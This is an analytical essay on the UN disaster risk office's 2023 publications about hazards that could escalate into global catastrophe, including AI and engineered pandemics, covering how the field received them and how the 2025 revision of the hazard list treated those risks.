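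In the more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts a more informative question: how likely was each of 24 AI risks to cause catastrophic harm? The estimates were above 5 per cent for every risk. For some, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, they stayed above 10 per cent even assuming that people take pragmatic measures to reduce the harm.

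The experts behind these percentages may have expected much smaller catastrophes than Stauffer and colleagues had in mind. The research group MIT FutureTech used a severity scale for an expert study of AI risk in which the top category, "catastrophic", starts at more than 1 million deaths. A tenth of humanity would be about 800 times as many. If Saeri and colleagues used the same scale, as seems likely, their results support concern about AI disasters in general more than concern about human extinction.

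### Engineered pathogens

The briefing note covers biotechnology, the other subject of the March study, under deadly pandemics. Stauffer and colleagues distinguished natural pandemics from those that start with a pathogen someone has created or modified. But the two share one entry, so the survey can't show whether respondents were worried about laboratories or were thinking of COVID-19.

The authors considered an engineered pandemic less likely than a natural one but possibly a greater risk. Both judgements can be true. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a natural pandemic that kills 10 million people, and a 0.1 per cent chance of an engineered one that kills 800 million. The expected toll is 200,000 deaths a year from natural pandemics and 800,000 from engineered ones, even though an engineered pandemic is 20 times less likely. The second judgement therefore depends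 on whether an engineered pathogen could be that much worse.

They gave several reasons why it might. Someone could design the pathogen to spread faster, kill more of those infected or resist existing drugs and vaccines. They even suggested it could target particular populations. An attack, or a suspected one, could also cause political tension that a natural outbreak would not, and countries that suspect each other are less likely to share samples and data.

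Their supporting citations are poor. The endnote for the passage on spread, virulence and resistance to treatment cites a 2018 model of the probability of nuclear war. This is presumably a numbering mistake, and there are others, but it leaves readers unable to check the central claim. They supported the claim that AI could help people create pathogens with works on drug discovery, protein structures, new chemicals and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. These works show that the tools were improving, but they are indirect evidence about engineered pandemics.

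The authors also used "gain-of-function research" to mean the deliberate creation or modification of pathogens. The term usually refers to experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability, and most are harmless. This wording blurs the difference between making a weapon and studying how a virus might adapt to humans, which need very different kinds of oversight.

### Ten characteristics and ten failures of governance

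Nobody can list every future danger, so Stauffer and colleagues looked for features that the worst hazards share. They wanted governments to be able to prepare for those features and be less surprised by unforeseen hazards. The researchers matched each of the ten features with a weakness in how governments manage risk and a historical example.

| Characteristic | Weakness in governance | Example |
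|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth and self-propagation | Inadequate preparedness | West African Ebola outbreak, 2014–2016 |
| Global scope | Institutions that act only within their own borders or fields | COVID-19 pandemic |
| Severe, rapid cascades across sectors | Ineffective coordination | Fukushima nuclear disaster, 2011 |
| Irreversible changes to society and the economy | Rigid systems | Financial crisis, 2007–2008 |
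| Ability to bypass response and recovery | Overwhelmed capacities | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| Erosion of trust and cooperation | Fragile cooperation | Cold War, 1947–1991 |
| Uncertainty and complexity | Difficulty in managing uncertainty | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
| Shared ownership between governments | Unclear responsibilities | European migrant crisis, 2015–2016 |
| Technological origins | Rules that lag behind technology | H5N1 bird flu research, 2011 |
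| Emerging and development-driven | Lack of anticipation | Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 |

The word "shared" overstates how common these characteristics are among the hazards. A volcanic eruption, for example, does not propagate itself, come from technology or result from development. The authors conceded that only some of the hazards come from technology, and they usually illustrated a characteristic with just one or two hazards. The ability to overwhelm every response is also close to being part of their definition of a global catastrophe, so any hazard that could cause one would be expected to have it.

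The survey did not check whether other hazards lack these characteristics, so it does not show that the characteristics identify dangerous hazards. Seasonal influenza, for example, spreads exponentially, reaches every continent and needs cooperation between governments, but it was not in the top ten. The characteristics are more useful as a checklist of questions to ask about a new hazard than for predicting which hazards will escalate.

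The authors acknowledged that the historical examples are all much smaller than a global catastrophe. Some fit well, such as Fukushima, where an earthquake caused a tsunami, the tsunami caused a nuclear accident, and poor communication between the operator, the regulators and the government made the crisis worse.

The Ebola outbreak only partly fits. There were more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths, and the World Health Organization later acknowledged weak surveillance and a lack of coordination in its response. But deaths would have had to double about 16 more times to reach 800 million, and health workers brought the outbreak under control long before that by isolating patients, tracing their contacts and making burials safe. Ebola does illustrate a failure to prepare, as the authors intended, but it also shows that people can stop exponential growth after a bad start.

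Chernobyl is a poor example of a failure to anticipate a new danger. By 1986 nuclear power stations had been operating for about three decades, and the Three Mile Island accident in the United States had happened seven years earlier. The paper itself attributes the Chernobyl accident to design flaws, human error and inadequate safety rules. Those are failures to control a known hazard, and more foresight would not have helped much if the people in charge ignored what they already knew.

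The authors wrote that mistrust during the Cold War hindered joint efforts against shared threats such as nuclear proliferation. It did, but rivals who distrusted each other could still agree on rules when both saw an advantage. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970 and, as Sundaram and Mani note, the biological weapons ban did in 1975. The Soviet Union then secretly broke the biological weapons ban with a huge weapons programme. The period therefore supports the authors' point about fragile cooperation mainly when it comes to compliance, which matters for AI and biotechnology because cheating may also be easy to hide there.

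The bird flu case is closest to the concerns of the March study. In 2011 two research groups independently made strains of H5N1 that spread more easily between mammals than the natural virus. Scientists, officials and security experts argued about whether the work was worth the risk of an accident or misuse, but by then the strains already existed. This is the kind of lag between rules and technology that the study describes.

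### What the authors recommended

Stauffer and colleagues drew eight conclusions, four for research and four for governance, which UNDRR and its partners later discussed in online dialogues. The four for research were that researchers should concentrate on the most critical threats, learn from large disasters such as Ebola and COVID-19, improve their models and look for "circuit-breaker" actions that could slow or stop an escalating disaster.

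The circuit-breaker idea is the most useful of these. An electrical breaker cuts the current before a fault starts a fire, and nobody has to predict which appliance will fail. A large food reserve could similarly limit deaths after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, because both would kill mainly through hunger. A direct line between two governments could keep a false alarm from starting a war. The authors didn't list such circuit breakers, leaving others to identify them and work out what they would cost.

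They also claimed that a focus on realistic worst cases "increases resilience to all disasters, including the most likely ones". This is true of some measures, such as strengthening hospitals, which helps both in a pandemic and after an earthquake. It is much less true of others, such as limits on risky virus experiments, which do not protect a village from floods. A poor country that spends its small disaster budget on extreme risks may have less left for sirens and river defences, and the authors did not discuss how it should choose.

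They recommended that governments act both nationally and internationally, since no single institution has the legitimacy to act for the whole world. They wanted public bodies to work with companies, ministries to plan together, and richer countries' practices to spread through capacity-building. They also proposed better standard procedures and regular tests of contingency plans, with steps to halt escalation built in. None of the eight conclusions mentions AI or biotechnology by name, sets a deadline or assigns a task to a particular organisation.

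One recommendation is that governments focus on the hazards with the greatest potential to escalate instead of the most frequent ones. The survey offers little help with this because its list is unranked, its question did not cover probability, and at least one entry is hard to defend. A finance minister dividing money between pandemics, volcanoes and algal blooms could not tell from the results which should get more.

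The authors also thought that "central parts of governments" would probably have to deal with global catastrophic and existential risks, so that these do not become an extra burden on disaster management authorities. This recommendation is sensible, because a national disaster agency cannot regulate AI companies or negotiate arms control. But it is awkward for UNDRR, which usually works with those agencies and has far less contact with the offices of presidents and prime ministers.

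## How disaster risk practitioners and critics responded

Disaster specialists wrote little about UNDRR's two publications, and neither the study on AI and biotechnology nor the briefing note on escalating hazards seems to have received a detailed published review. The record consists mainly of two online discussions that UNDRR organised, the minutes of a workshop, and a few event listings and citations. The best-argued objections are to existential risk research in general rather than to UNDRR's publications, and some predate both, but they can still be tested against what UNDRR published.

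### The Global Risk Dialogues

In November 2023, UNDRR held two online Global Risk Dialogues about the briefing note, which were the closest thing to a public debate on it. The first, on 13 November, covered research, and the second covered governance. UNDRR first announced the second for 20 November but probably postponed it, since the German disaster committee DKKV listed the session for 28 November.

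The two programmes had 13 places for speakers, chairs and moderators. Eight went to staff of UNDRR, the International Science Council and the Simon Institute, three of the organisations that had produced the note. Three of the note's authors, Jenty Kirsch-Wood, Maxime Stauffer and Anne-Sophie Stevance, filled five of those eight places between them. The other five places went to these people:

| Speaker | Position | Session |
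|---|---|---|
| Fabrice Renaud | Professor of environmental risk, University of Glasgow | Research |
| Sumaya Nur Adan | Scholar, University of Cambridge | Research |
| Shanna McClain | Disasters programme manager, NASA Earth Science | Governance |
| Matthew Lim | Health attaché, US Mission in Geneva | Governance |
| Barbara Carby | Former head of Jamaica's disaster preparedness office | Governance |

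Even this group was not wholly independent. Stauffer and colleagues named Carby as a contributor to the note, and CSER, the fourth organisation behind it, is based at Cambridge.

The agendas assumed the note's main conclusion was correct. UNDRR wanted the first session to share good practice, discuss how research could reveal weaknesses in the systems people depend on, and "call for" researchers to study hazards that could set off a global catastrophe. In the second, it planned to call on policymakers to close gaps in governance. Speakers were asked how to give these hazards more attention, but the programme had no item on whether the extra attention was justified. This is normal for an event that promotes a publication, but the dialogues are therefore weak evidence of what the disaster field thought.

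Carby could have provided such a test. She had run Jamaica's disaster office and founded the one in the Cayman Islands, and would have known what a small agency can take on between hurricane seasons. UNDRR posted recordings of both sessions but apparently no written summary, so there is no written record of whether she or anyone else disagreed with the authors.

The EU's civil protection network listed UNDRR's dialogue event, as did Ibict, a Brazilian institute for scientific information, in *Governing the drivers of global and existential catastrophes* (2023). Both listings largely repeat UNDRR's own wording. They show that the invitation reached people in Europe and Brazil, but not how those people responded.

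### The workshop in May 2023

Six months earlier, on 4 May, Stauffer had presented the March study's argument to disaster researchers at an online IRDR workshop, the first preparatory session for IRDR's 2023 conference. Fewer than a third of the 365 people who registered attended.

The organisers had tied the workshop to a research priority on using technology and data to reduce risk, so most speakers talked about technology as a tool. According to IRDR's record, Bapon Fakhruddin of the Green Climate Fund said that disaster work lagged behind other industries in handling data. Shiling Xu, who taught at a Red Cross academy in China, said telecommunications networks could not give rescuers the timely information they needed. Pradip Khatiwada of the Youth Innovation Lab described an experiment in Nepal that successfully shared disaster data with the government.

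IRDR did not record anyone answering Stauffer directly. The engineer Li Pan came nearest, acknowledging that generative AI had caused fear but urging people to face the new era "confidently and positively". The moderator, Qunli Han, said in closing that the international community needed to guard the "lines and boundaries" of technological progress. This was closer to Stauffer's view, but Han wanted to keep technology centred on people, and IRDR did not record him mentioning human survival.

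The minutes contain no audience response to Stauffer's remarks on existential risk, so they do not show whether listeners agreed, disagreed or were uninterested. The agenda allowed only 15 minutes for questions after seven speakers on seven different subjects, and people who had signed up to hear about data naturally asked about data.

### Who used the publications

Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund, made the clearest use of UNDRR's report by a public body outside the UN. It turned the report's point that people can misuse biotechnology and AI into questions for discussion, such as what would happen if the deployment of a technology led to a major disaster, or if developers paid more attention to misuse. This is a sensible use of the report, since a foresight exercise needs only a plausible danger. Sitra did not assess whether UNDRR was right that the worst case is becoming more likely.

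The scholars Sundaram and Mani cite the briefing note as a sign that global catastrophic risk is gaining attention in national and international forums. They correctly describe it as a UNDRR report, but they were also two of its seven authors, so their citation is little evidence that the note persuaded anyone new.

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) analysed the literature, starting from 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. Their list of earlier efforts to survey the field includes RAND's 2024 assessment and a search for neglected risks from the same year, but not the briefing note, which had a similar purpose. Sundaram co-wrote both the review and the note, so the team almost certainly knew about the note, but they may have thought of it as a policy document.

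No government appears to have publicly cited either publication as a reason for changing a policy. The United States sent an official, Lim, to discuss the note in the second dialogue, but American interest in the subject predates both publications. Congress passed a law on global catastrophic risk in 2022, before either appeared.

GNDR, a global civil society network of organisations that work on disasters in local communities, sent a delegation to the General Assembly's meeting in May 2023. *Taking stock and moving forward*, Concepcion Raba's (2023) account of the meeting for the network, does not mention existential risk, AI or biotechnology, although the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Stauffer spoke about all three there.

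GNDR wanted governments to invest at the local level and give communities a say in decisions. It also objected that the political declaration left out support for countries affected by conflict. It called for "risk-informed development", a phrase that also appears in the subtitle of UNDRR's study. For GNDR this meant starting from what local people know about the dangers they face, an approach that would help little with an engineered virus that does not yet exist. The network should not be counted as an opponent of work on extreme risks, because the account contains no argument against it.

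### Whether rare catastrophes deserve the money

The most natural objection for a disaster manager is that floods and storms kill people every year, while the catastrophes in UNDRR's publications may never happen. The best evidence that officials raise this objection comes from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's 2022 review, which predates both publications. The institute reported being asked "why focus on unlikely things" when nearly everything already happening seems dangerous too.

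The institute blamed this partly on officials' poor grasp of how risks are distributed. That is a little unfair, because someone who understands probability perfectly could reasonably ask the same question. The institute's remedy was long conversations with officials and shared points of reference, such as COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, which it called "a blessing in disguise". Such examples make a catastrophe easier to imagine, but they don't help a minister decide how much to spend on the risk.

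A better reply compares expected deaths. In the midterm review, UNDRR put the average toll of disasters at 42,833 deaths a year, excluding COVID-19. A global catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill 800 million people. If such catastrophes had about a 1 in 19,000 chance of happening each year, or roughly half a per cent per century, their expected toll would match that of ordinary disasters. Many researchers would put the chance higher. The comparison requires no assumptions about people in the distant future, because it counts only people alive when disaster strikes.

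This shows that the problem may be large, but not that spending money on it does much good. Suppose a flood warning system saves 100 lives a year. To save as many on average, a project on global catastrophe would have to cut the yearly chance of 800 million deaths by 1 in 8 million, say from 800 in 8 million to 799 in 8 million. Nobody could ever check whether the project had achieved this reduction, however easy it sounds, whereas an evaluator can count the people who left their homes before the flood. A cautious official can therefore accept the whole argument about expected deaths and still fund the flood warning system.

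Psychology may also play a part. Jehn and colleagues describe the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's idea of a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect extreme risks for reasons that don't apply to ordinary ones. People find it hard to worry about something they have never experienced, and a vast number of deaths moves them less than the story of one. Threats of punishment also don't deter people if the catastrophe would destroy the courts. If officials do spend too little on such risks, these reasons might explain why.

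Disaster agencies also need not pay for work on these risks. Stauffer and colleagues wanted the central parts of government to take them on so that disaster managers would not have to, and the Simon Institute, not UNDRR, paid for the note's survey and literature review. Apart from staff time, the two publications cannot have taken much away from work on floods. The objection would be stronger if UNDRR began to spend its small unrestricted budget on the subject.

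### Whose idea of catastrophe

The fullest criticism of existential risk research came from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of CSER argued that the field's dominant approach rests on values that few people share. CSER later helped to produce the briefing note. The paper appeared more than a year before the UNDRR publications and addressed the field as a whole.

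They called the approach "techno-utopian" and traced it to three beliefs:

- **Transhumanism** sees value in humans developing into something beyond the present species.
- **Total utilitarianism** seeks the greatest possible sum of well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist.
- **Strong longtermism** holds that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is expected to have the best effect on the far future.

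Together, these beliefs can make a tiny reduction in extinction risk seem enormously valuable. One of the lower estimates that Cremer and Kemp cite is 10 quadrillion future people if humanity never leaves Earth. On that figure, a project that cut the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives in expectation, and almost any project presented as reducing extinction risk would rank above the flood sirens.

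The beliefs also affect what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential catastrophe covers any permanent failure to reach humanity's technological potential. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which most people would probably find absurd.

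As evidence that these views are unusual, they cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of whom were men. Neither survey measured public views on extinction, and they accept that an unpopular view may still be correct. They argue that a small group with unusual values should not steer decisions that affect everyone. They note that the field depends heavily on very rich donors, and give its appearance in a report by the UN Secretary-General as an example of its growing influence.

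The book version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) adds that the dominant approach pushes the field away from best practice in disaster risk reduction. It also warns of "response risk", the danger that researchers recommend measures that do more harm than good. It calls for researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, state their moral assumptions openly, and let a much wider range of people judge their proposals.

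UNDRR's publications avoid much of this. Stauffer and colleagues defined existential risk as extinction or the irreversible collapse of society, without mentioning technological potential. They used the disaster field's concepts of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and surveyed 254 of its specialists. Concern about these risks also doesn't depend on longtermism. Jehn and colleagues cite the researcher Seth Baum, who concluded that near-term benefits alone justify most measures against global catastrophe, though some make sense only for the sake of the far future.

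The criticism about who is in charge is harder to answer. The Simon Institute, which led the study and paid for the survey, had told its supporters that it wanted to bring longtermism into international institutions. Readers who didn't know this could not take it into account. The institute had also heard the objection about values in person. It reported that officials often thought the proposed solutions relied too much on "techno-utopian worldviews" that clashed with their idea of living within the planet's limits. Cremer and Kemp made much the same complaint in nearly the same words.

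The field's narrow membership is well documented. Jehn and colleagues found that authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed about 60 per cent of publications, close to the share that Sundaram and Mani found in another database. About three-quarters of authors were men, including the ten most prolific. Sundaram and Mani searched only for work in English, which must exaggerate the imbalance somewhat. They state that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but their appendix lists centres at Kyoto and Peking universities as mainly dedicated to them.

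Taking the subject to the UN is arguably the right response to this problem, because poor countries have a vote there but not on the board of a research institute in Cambridge. They can also use that vote to refuse the subject, and in the negotiations of March 2023 the G77 asked that no new issues be added.

### Whether the UN could do anything about it

The last objection is that the UN is too weak to matter. A commenter on the Simon Institute's 2022 review had raised it, citing the New START nuclear treaty as an example. The institute had promised to explain elsewhere why it chose the UN, and in the meantime claimed only that the UN had "some agenda-setting and policy design power".

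Sundaram and Mani provide plenty of evidence that sceptics could use. The Security Council is the only UN body that can compel states to act, and its five permanent members are also the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The treaty commits them to disarm, but the Council has never enforced that commitment. In 2022 Russia used the Biological Weapons Convention's complaint procedure for the first time, accusing Ukraine and the United States of breaking the ban. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence. The United States could have vetoed the proposal even if the evidence had been good.

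Making an agreement legally binding does not guarantee that states will follow it or that it will last, either. The International Health Regulations bind states to prepare for epidemics, but many applied them only in part before COVID-19 and some deliberately ignored them. Agreements outside the UN have hardly been more durable. The United States and Russia have abandoned their treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles, and New START was due to expire in February 2026.

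Asteroids are the best counterexample. In 2013 a UN committee on outer space recommended closer cooperation, which led to two international networks, one to track dangerous objects and the other to plan space missions against them. Neither can give orders to governments. In late 2024 astronomers found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, with more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth. That crossed the agreed threshold for a warning, so the tracking network informed governments and organised more observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. An asteroid of that size could have wrecked a city but not civilisation, though the procedure would be the same for a larger one.

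Asteroids are an easy case because no country owns one or makes money from it, and every government wants the same outcome. The incentives are mixed for disease, since a country that reports an outbreak promptly helps everyone else but may lose its tourists for a year. AI is harder still because the companies that build the most capable systems, and the governments that host them, expect to gain from developing AI further. The UN office works by persuasion, and it would be asking both to give up some of that gain.

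## What changed in the agency's work after 2023

UNDRR's reference list of hazards is the clearest test of whether its work changed after 2023. In their 2023 briefing note, Stauffer and colleagues suggested that UNDRR consider the absence of AI and climate change when it next updated the list. The update, published in June 2025, has no entry for AI, climate change or engineered organisms.

### How the hazard list changed

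The briefing note did not prompt the update. The International Science Council, which keeps the list with UNDRR, says this "light-touch review" began in August 2023, the month before the note came out. Regular updates were already the first recommendation of the 2020 report that introduced the list.

According to UNDRR and the International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), a steering group from 18 organisations oversaw eight technical teams, one for each type of hazard, and 330 authors and reviewers took part. UNDRR announced 282 hazards on 4 June in *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (2025), but the final total in its *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) is 281. That version was launched online on 18 August, according to IRDR's *UNDRR and ISC Launch Updated Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025). UNDRR's glossary still gives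 282.

The 2025 numbers below come from PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025).

| Type of hazard | Entries in 2020 | Entries in 2025 | Examples of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 88 | 83 | Marburg virus added |
| Meteorological and hydrological | 60 | 53 | Marine heatwaves added |
| Technological | 53 | 50 | Tunnel failure and four cyber hazards added |
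| Geological | 35 | 25 | Earthquake entries merged |
| Chemical | 25 | 27 | Ammonium nitrate added |
| Environmental | 24 | 24 | Acid rain moved in, soil erosion moved out |
| Extraterrestrial | 9 | 10 | Space debris added |
| Societal | 8 | 9 | Suicide clusters moved in from biological hazards |

Most of the fall from 302 came from combining overlapping entries. The old list had four entries for tsunamis, separated by cause, and the new one has a single entry because the wave is equally dangerous whatever causes it. Volcanic entries fell from 12 to five. This would help anyone repeating the 2023 survey of experts, since respondents' answers would be split between fewer near-duplicates. But airbursts, meteorite impacts and near-Earth objects still have separate entries, so answers about asteroids could be split as before.

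Being on the list has practical consequences for a hazard, because UNDRR uses the list to standardise hazard names in the Sendai Framework Monitor and in its system for tracking disaster losses. The World Health Organization has also built the list into its own reference system. In the Maldives, officials and others matched local words for hazards to the list, then reviewed which hazards concerned them most. That work contributed to the country's disaster strategy for 2024 to 2030. A country could not do the same matching for AI, because the list has no entry for it.

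Being on the list does not by itself bring funding, though. Volcanic ash has been listed since 2020, yet in 2023 ministers from Barbados and Seychelles still complained that it did not count as a qualifying disaster. They must have meant a different list, presumably one that funders use.

### Whether AI could have had an entry

One defence of the omission is that the list's rules exclude "complex human activities and processes" that are hard to reduce to one hazard or a few. AI as a whole surely fits that description, since people use it for purposes as different as translation and weapons.

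However, the rule would still allow some AI failures onto the list. Suppose the software that balances a country's electricity supply misreads an unusual situation and cuts off three cities for two days. This failure meets all three criteria because it harms whole communities, it has a measurable place and duration, and engineers can prepare for it by testing the software and keeping manual controls. Statisticians would currently record it as a power outage, so 50 such failures over ten years would look like 50 ordinary blackouts.

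The revision also introduced a format that would suit AI well. UNDRR and the International Science Council call it a "chapeau" profile, a general entry for a family of hazards too numerous to list individually. Geologists distinguish at least 19 categories of landslide, for example, and there are even more toxic gases. The chapeau profile for persistent organic pollutants covers both recognised pollutants and those "yet to be recognized". The partners were therefore willing to list hazards that nobody had fully identified, and a general profile for failures of AI systems would be no vaguer.

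The chemical team's method suggests a possible reason why AI was left out. The team paid particular attention to the scale and frequency of past events. Ammonium nitrate gained an entry because of its long record of large explosions, while phosphine lost its entry because incidents with it tend to be much smaller. If the technological team used the same approach, it may have left AI out because AI had no comparable record by 2025. This is a guess, since the partners' summary of the technological changes does not mention AI. Relying on past events would also be a bad standard for existential risk, because the first such event could wipe out humanity.

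The technological team's membership may also have mattered. Its eight members came from the Green Climate Fund, the UN Environment Programme, the World Health Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the engineering company RINA. Some of these organisations use AI or discuss its regulation, but none exists mainly to study it.

The people running the revision very likely knew about the gap. Jenty Kirsch-Wood led the work for UNDRR and Anne-Sophie Stevance for the International Science Council, and both had co-written the briefing note. Bapon Fakhruddin, who sat on the steering group and the technological team, had spoken at the same May 2023 workshop as Maxime Stauffer. They may have thought AI did not belong on the list, failed to persuade others that it did, or had no time for it in a light-touch review.

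### Cyber hazards

The new list does partly cover misuse of AI through its seven cyber hazards: malware, data breaches, advanced persistent threats, denial of service, supply chain attacks, cyberbullying and social engineering. PreventionWeb defines social engineering as persuading a target to reveal information or do something for illegitimate reasons. This definition covers a forged voice on the telephone, whether or not AI produced it.

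The 2012 definition of advanced persistent threats fits less well because it refers to an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. One of the main worries about AI is that it could let people with neither carry out such attacks, and the definition would not clearly cover them.

The bigger problem is that the new list covers accidents less well than the 2020 list did. The 2020 list had separate entries for misconfigured software and hardware, systems that fail to work together, and outages, all of which can happen without an attacker. The technological team merged these and several other entries into four new ones, which all describe attacks or the methods attackers use. An AI system that does harm because it was badly built or badly understood would have fitted the old list slightly better than the new one.

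### Engineered organisms

The closest entry to an engineered pathogen is "biological agents". UNDRR's *Biological Agents* defines these as microorganisms, or toxins from living things, that people produce and release deliberately to cause disease and death. The profile doesn't mention genetic engineering or synthetic organisms. An engineered virus released on purpose would still fall within the definition, which doesn't depend on how the virus was made.

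An engineered virus that escaped from a laboratory by accident would not fit the hazard, which covers only deliberate release. Officials could record the resulting outbreak under an entry such as airborne diseases, but that entry would not show where the virus came from. The profile recommends better biosafety and notes that fighting could damage laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, but it does not include the danger from laboratories in the hazard itself.

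The profile's main example is the anthrax sent through the American mail in 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the number of victims depends mostly on how much an attacker can distribute, but a virus engineered to spread easily could reach every country from a single release. The profile mentions in one sentence that some agents can cause epidemics. Other profiles include a diagram of related hazards, while this one says only that they depend on the agent released.

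The older list was not much different in this case. The profile's references are mostly to the World Health Organization and American health agencies, and include neither the March 2023 study nor the briefing note.

### What became of the ten escalating hazards

The new list also shows how little the briefing note's results affected the hazards that were already on it.

| Hazard in the briefing note's top ten | Position on the 2025 list |
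|---|---|
| Volcanic gases and aerosols | Kept |
| Deadly pandemics | No single entry, but pandemic influenza, COVID-19 and many other diseases kept |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Two entries merged into one |
| Harmful algal blooms | Kept, but no longer under aquaculture |
| Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Nuclear agents kept; no entry for nuclear winter |
| Radiation agents | Merged with radioactive material |
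| Infrastructure disruption | Critical infrastructure failure and power outages kept |
| Hazards related to the Internet of things | Entry removed in the reorganisation of cyber hazards |
| International armed conflict | Kept |
| Environmental degradation from conflict | Kept |

The removal of the Internet of things entry is the most telling change. Specialists had picked it as one of the ten hazards most able to grow into a global catastrophe, but less than two years later the technological team decided it did not need its own profile. The decision was probably sensible, since the briefing note's case for the hazard was weak and the new cyber entries are clearer. But it suggests that the team did not treat the ten hazards as a priority.

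Profiles have standard headings, which include the definition, drivers, impacts, relevant treaties, monitoring and risk management. None covers a hazard's potential to escalate. The revision's reference list of 19 works includes a 2022 briefing note on systemic risk from the same partnership, but not the 2023 note on escalation. The International Science Council's timeline of the project also lists the 2022 note and omits the later one.

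### How hazards set each other off

Most profiles now have a section on how the hazard interacts with others, which does resemble what Stauffer and colleagues wanted. The briefing note had argued that combinations of hazards would lead to global catastrophe. In a joint foreword, Kamal Kishore, who has replaced Mami Mizutori as head of UNDRR, and Peter Gluckman, president of the International Science Council, said that covering these interactions was one of the revision's two main aims. The other was to update the science. They wrote of "a rapidly changing world" but did not mention AI or biotechnology.

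The idea has older and more obvious causes than the briefing note. The 2020 report had already recommended work on cascading and complex hazards. Users also asked for it in a 2023 survey with 154 respondents. Specialists from MYRIAD-EU, a European research project on multiple hazards, then wrote the background note on the concept. The briefing note may have encouraged the idea slightly through Kirsch-Wood and Stevance, but the section would very probably exist without it.

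UNDRR and the International Science Council distinguish three ways in which hazards interact:

- **Triggering**: one hazard causes another. A tropical storm makes a slope collapse, the mud and rain flood the sewers, and cholera follows.
- **Amplification**: one hazard makes another more likely or more severe, as drought does with wildfires.
- **Compounding**: two hazards strike the same region or period and do a different amount of harm together than they would separately, such as an earthquake during extreme cold.

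The new diagrams show only triggering, to keep them simple. Each has the hazard in the middle, the hazards that can trigger it above, and those it can trigger below. The text describes amplification where information is available.

This choice is reasonable for local emergency planning but poor for studying global catastrophe. Stauffer and colleagues had described AI mainly as amplifying other hazards, so even if AI had an entry, the diagrams would leave out most of what they feared from it.

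The chains also leave out crop failure and famine, which are important steps in how a huge volcanic eruption could kill a billion people. The list includes the earlier steps of volcanic gases, cold and frost. The partners presumably regard crop failure and famine as consequences of hazards, not hazards themselves. That is consistent with their definitions, but hunger would cause most of the deaths after either a volcanic or a nuclear winter.

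The partners accept that the section is only a first step and want to extend it to amplification and compounding. They also recommend standard definitions for exposure and vulnerability, since nobody has yet done comparable work on those. Such definitions could eventually help research on extreme risks more than an AI entry would. For instance, a shared way to measure how long a country could feed itself without imports would be useful for a volcanic winter, a pandemic and a failure of computer networks.

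### A review that appeared late

Sundaram and Mani's review was published in May 2025, but UNDRR and the International Science Council had commissioned it for the briefing note. The decision to pay attention to existential risk therefore dates from 2023 or earlier, and the review's publication date is weak evidence that UNDRR had returned to the subject.

Sundaram and Mani kept working on the text. They cite a study from 2025 and describe Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024, as "now-shuttered". But both study existential risk at CSER as their ordinary job, and academics often finish a commissioned paper long after the client has stopped needing it. Sundaram and Mani thank Kirsch-Wood, Stevance and Virginia Murray for their support but don't say when they received it. Murray also chaired the steering group for the new hazard list.

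The review was supposed to inform the choice of hazards "with potential catastrophic and existential impacts" that UNDRR should consider. It came out within weeks of the revised hazard list, which had no such category and did not cite the review.

A small slip in the review's terms of reference may show how the partners' language changed. Sundaram and Mani call the briefing note "Hazards with Catastrophic or Existential Potential", but its published title is *Hazards with Escalation Potential*. The longer title looks like an earlier working version, which would mean that someone chose milder words before publication.

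The review helps explain why the two fields could work together. It follows a history by Simon Beard and Phil Torres that divides research on existential risk into three overlapping waves. The first came from worried scientists, especially nuclear physicists, who described simple chains of events, such as nuclear war causing fires, then soot, then famine. The second came from philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. In the third, researchers from many disciplines study how failures spread through connected systems and look for critical vulnerabilities. Disaster specialists had been moving in the same direction for their own reasons, as the new section on interacting hazards shows. Some of what looks like one field influencing the other is therefore probably the two reaching similar ideas independently.

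### The UN Global Risk Report

The UN's most substantial work on global risk since 2023, the *Global Risk Report*, came from Secretary-General António Guterres rather than UNDRR. He had proposed it in *Our Common Agenda*, and he wrote the preface and made the commitments at the end.

The United Nations first drew over 100 risks from more than 40 existing risk reports. The Pardee Center for International Futures at the University of Denver defined each risk, reviewed the research on it and estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050. More than 20 specialists from across the UN then reviewed a shorter list. Two of Guterres's senior management committees approved the final list of 28.

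Those specialists came from departments on the Secretary-General's Executive Committee and from selected UN agencies, and UNDRR may have supplied one of them. But the account of the method doesn't name UNDRR or give it a special role. The 2023 publications cannot have prompted the idea, because Guterres had announced it 18 months before UNDRR published its study. At most, they were among the reports that the Pardee Center or UN staff read.

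The *Global Risk Report* covers both technologies in UNDRR's March 2023 study but defines their dangers differently. The United Nations describes the risk from AI and other frontier technologies as intended or unintended harm from progress in AI. Its examples are inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation, and do not include loss of control over AI. Its definition of biorisks covers disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, which avoids the gap in UNDRR's profile of biological agents.

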